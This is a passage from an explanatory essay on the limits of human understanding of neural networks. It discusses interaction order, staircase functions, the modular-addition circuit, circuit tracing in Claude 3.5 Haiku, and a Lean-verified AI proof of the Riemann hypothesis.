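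The method has other limits as a measure of arity. Each phrase is either visible or hidden, so the rules don't cover what would happen if a phrase were changed rather than hidden. The researchers choose the ten pieces, so no rule can have an order above ten, and a phrase of several words counts as one variable. The rules also describe one input at a time, though many recur across inputs. A list of 100 rules covered 83 percent of the noticeable rules in photographs of people with glasses and 69 percent of those in 3D scans of motorbikes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

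These networks do contain higher-order rules, but many of them may not be worth teaching. To test this, the group trained two image networks of the same design on separate halves of a dataset and checked which rules appeared in both. The two networks shared more than 70 percent of the effect of first-order rules, compared with about 33 percent for sixth-order rules. The shared third suggests that the sixth-order effect was not all noise, but the rest presumably reflects accidents of the particular images each network saw. The order in which networks learn fits this explanation. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes networks that first lose the medium- and high-order interactions they had before training, then learn low-order ones, and only later learn higher ones. In the 2026 experiments, the later phase coincided with overfitting, in which a network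 increasingly fits its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that many kinds of network represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and middle orders weakly. This seems to contradict the picture above, but they define order differently. Their order is the number of other variables visible when they measure how much each of two variables changes the effect of the other.

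Suppose a network responds only when three particular patches of an image, out of ten, are all visible. Any two of these patches interact only if the third is visible. Their average interaction is zero when none of the other eight patches are visible, half its full size when four are, and its full size when all eight are. A relation among only three patches and an output would therefore look like an interaction of the highest order. So strong high-order interactions in this sense are weak evidence that networks learn relations among very many variables.

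### Functions that networks can build up to

The way networks learn gives another reason to expect that people can split some of what they learn. Gradient training repeatedly changes a network's connections in whichever direction most reduces its errors. It works best when small improvements lead towards the answer. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identified a class of functions with many variables for which such improvements exist. A simple example is

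f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each variable is +1 or −1.

The last term is hard to find on its own because it is a form of parity, so knowing only x₁ and x₂ doesn't help predict it. The full function is easier because x₁ alone predicts part of f. Once the network has found x₁, it can multiply x₁ by x₂ to predict a little more, and then multiply that product by x₃. The function is called a "staircase" because each term is a step up to the next.

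Suppose six variables out of 100 matter. Searching for all six at once means choosing among about 1.2 billion possible sets, but if each variable can be confirmed before looking for the next, there are at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 95 = 585 candidates to check. Networks don't search through a list like this, but the comparison shows why the lower terms matter. Abbe and colleagues proved that a particular layer-by-layer training method can learn staircase functions in time that grows only as a power of the number of variables. In their experiments, a more standard network trained in the usual way also learned such functions.

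A staircase is useful to people because it is already segmented. To calculate f, a person can keep a running product and a running total, and again no step relates more than three quantities. The staircase would also suggest teaching the effect of x₁ first, then how x₂ changes it, then how x₃ changes that.

However, people may not be able to segment everything a network learns. The theorem shows that a staircase is enough for one kind of training to succeed, but networks may also learn functions that don't have one. In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied functions in which several new variables have to enter together, and argued that training time grows steeply with the size of the largest such jump. A large network trained for long enough might therefore learn a function with a jump too large for a person to follow.

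The finished network also doesn't show the order in which it learned things, so anyone explaining it has to find the staircase again, which is another form of the planning problem. Researchers could make this easier by saving copies of the network during training. The finding that networks learn lower orders first is consistent with staircases, but it doesn't show that later interactions grew out of earlier ones.

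### Adding by rotation

The best worked example of a network explained in steps is a small one that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned a method that worked on new ones. The researchers then worked out that method.

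The network represents each number as a position on a circle. To add two numbers, it turns by the angle for one and then by the angle for the other. A full turn leads back to the start, so the final position gives the remainder.

In addition modulo 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

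A network has no protractor, so it stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine. School trigonometry gives rules for adding angles in this form:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 5 and 4, the cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first rule gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 after rounding. These are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2.

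The network then has to turn the angle back into a number. It gives every possible answer C a score of cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches the total. On one circle, the numbers next to the right answer also score well. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles, with a unit being a different fraction of a turn on each circle. With three circles, on which a unit is one, two or three sevenths of a turn, the scores for 5 + 4 are as follows.

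| Possible answer | One seventh | Two sevenths | Three sevenths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Wrong answers that do well on one circle do badly on another, and only the correct answer does well on all three. Nanda's network used five circles.

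Each of these operations relates at most three quantities, such as two numbers and their product. But with 113 possible answers and five circles, a person working by hand would need over 2,000 multiplications, additions and subtractions for a single sum. People understand the network by thinking of two turns of a dial, a chunk they had before they heard of the network, rather than by following all these operations. They can also reopen this chunk, because the trigonometric rules connect the turns to the numbers inside the network. They can then answer questions in several directions, such as which number would bring the dial from 5 to 2.

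The researchers were also lucky that rotations and their formulas were already centuries old, so they had to recognise a method rather than invent one. Addition also relates only two inputs and a result, which is within the limit on relational complexity however the network computes it. The example shows that people can take apart an unfamiliar method with many internal parts, but it gives little evidence about whether they can understand a concept that itself relates ten variables.

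Language models use a version of the same idea for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found parts of a model's activity that track the size of a number and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only these parts, the model still did much of its addition correctly. The method is less tidy than Nanda's because some features that models use for addition, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't correspond to a circle.

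### Tracing the steps of a language model

Most language model behaviour has no textbook formula. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a more general way to find the steps, and used it on a small model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process each word. This replacement is easier to interpret because only about one or two hundred of its millions of features are active at any word. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph with a node for each active feature and an arrow for each direct influence of one feature on another.

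For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has parallel paths. One path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Others estimate the sum at about 92. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. A person could segment the problem this way, though people don't learn to add this way at school.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network has to use intermediate steps here. A feature adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so their totals can't both be too low, and the feature would also be active for at least one wrong sum. The model instead uses features for particular pairs, such as "ends in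 6 plus ends in 9", and then combines them. So people aren't alone in needing intermediate variables, although the network needs them for a different reason.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a simple example with words. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a good test of an intermediate variable, because changing only that variable had the effect the explanation predicts. The explanation is still incomplete, since the model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas.

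In the addition example, similar tests gave less predictable results. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 of 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Someone who knows the steps can therefore understand how the model gets the right answer and still be unable to predict reliably what it would do if one of them changed.

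### Grouping features and pruning the graph

The full graph is far too large to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The table shows how far they could prune the graph for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features rather than from errors or anything the researchers removed.

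| Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 nodes are more than a person can relate in one decision, so the researchers group features by hand into larger units they call supernodes. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, DAG, and all three features had the same kind of effect on later ones, so treating them as one unit lost little for that prompt.

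This is conceptual chunking, and it has the usual weakness that a chunk suited to one question may not suit another. If the question were whether the word was in capitals, the three features would no longer be interchangeable. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Sometimes no single feature in the replacement network corresponds to the unit. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. "Say 'during'" is a useful unit for a person reading the graph, but it stands for many narrower features that are active on different prompts.

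Other researchers have tried to automate the grouping, after Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to sort features into groups based on their descriptions. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as groups made by people. The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. These systems save labour, but an automatic chunk can hide a relation just as easily as a handmade one. The capitals questions are also a limited test, because the researchers knew in advance which intermediate step to look for.

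### What the graphs leave out

If the replacement network runs entirely on its own, small errors build up from layer to layer. The best version for the small model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50 percent of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the two networks. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

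In one representative graph, the completeness score was 0.80. A stricter score, which counts only influence traceable through features back to the prompt, was 0.61. It is lower because errors can enter at every step. If features account for 80 percent of the input at each of two steps, only 64 percent of the result traces back to the start.

A more serious omission is that the graphs don't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. They take the model's attention on a given prompt as fixed. In one example, the model had to choose among three dates for the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that it answered B because of features at option B, but not how it had identified B as correct. Attention is itself an interaction, because it depends on how features at one word match features at another. Explaining it would mean considering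 pairs of features, and a hundred features at each of two words already make 10,000 pairs.

Fixing the attention also makes the graphs easy to segment. For a single prompt, each feature's input becomes a sum of the influences on it, which a person can go through one term at a time. But that sum holds only for that prompt. Similarly, the gardener in the earlier example couldn't work out what water does in the shade from knowing only how much it adds in rich soil and full sun. Recovering an interaction requires comparing graphs for several prompts.

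Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of changes inside the model. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. So a single step of the explanation is more reliable than a long chain of steps.

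Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. Their diagrams simplify further, through choices they call subjective. This is a low success rate if the aim is to give people a model's concepts whole. But it doesn't show that the other three quarters involve relations too complex for people. Some failures came from attention, some from error nodes and some from graphs that were too big to work through. No one has separated these causes from a limit on the number of variables people can relate.

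### A proof in millions of checked steps

A formal proof, by contrast, leaves out no part of the argument, and every step can be checked. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that the proof is correct, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

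Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks. An independently written program checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the proof depends and found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's tests confirmed that it proves the same theorems, and six checking programs accepted it.

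Formal proofs are an extreme form of segmentation. A typical step applies one known result to a few facts that the proof has already established. Some statements may still involve many quantities, so a person might not be able to take in every step. Even if they could, time would be an obstacle. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 1.5 million items, for eight hours every day, would need eight and a half years. The 76,000-line version would take about five months at a minute a line.

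Formal proofs also use chunks. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, an intermediate result, later steps can use it without referring to how it was proved. Those steps are valid whatever the lemma's proof looks like, so the proof can be ignored when checking them. But ignoring it may take away a lot of understanding, because a mathematician often wants to know which part of the proof made the lemma true and whether the same idea would work elsewhere.

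The shorter version shows how much the number of steps depends on the plan. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to shrink the original by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. That could remove only about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Rewriting removed more than 99 percent. So the length of the first explanation found is poor evidence of how complicated something is, and the same may be true of researchers' graphs of language models. Sernau's group also posted an edition with notes and guides for human readers. At about 300,000 lines, it is roughly four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that the version with the fewest steps is not the easiest to follow.

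Mathematicians say they don't yet understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the code without a written paper, which would have run to about 60,000 pages.

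All these comments date from the first ten days, so they show only that understanding lags behind checking, and it may still come. Attempts to explain the proof began at once. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems but reduces the inequality, which the Lean code proves, to 13 further statements without proving them. A reader can therefore follow how the parts fit together while taking the hardest part on trust.

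*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) goes further, dividing the proof into 14 components and summarizing it in three stages. Arithmetic provides an upper bound on certain sums over primes. Analysis uses the bound to rule out solutions on one side of a line, and a symmetry then forces the remaining ones onto the line. Anyone can keep three stages in mind, but the summary places nearly all the difficulty in the first, which involves long chains of constructions that most readers have never met. These readers have to treat the first stage as a single chunk, because the summary doesn't help them break it down. An expert in that part of number theory is better equipped to do so.

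De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs don't meet this standard. Their objection is about what the word "proof" should mean, and it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true. It does describe well what the checks failed to provide, since mathematicians can now confirm any step of the AI's argument, but most could not say why it takes the route it does.

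A proof also differs from a concept inside a network because it is a public text that has to state everything it relies on. Whether it is correct doesn't depend on what happened inside Claude when the model wrote it. An explanation of one of AlphaZero's concepts has to match the network's own activity, and no tool like Lean exists to check that match. A mathematician could understand all 76,000 lines of the proof and still not know which features Claude used to find it or why Claude tried that approach.
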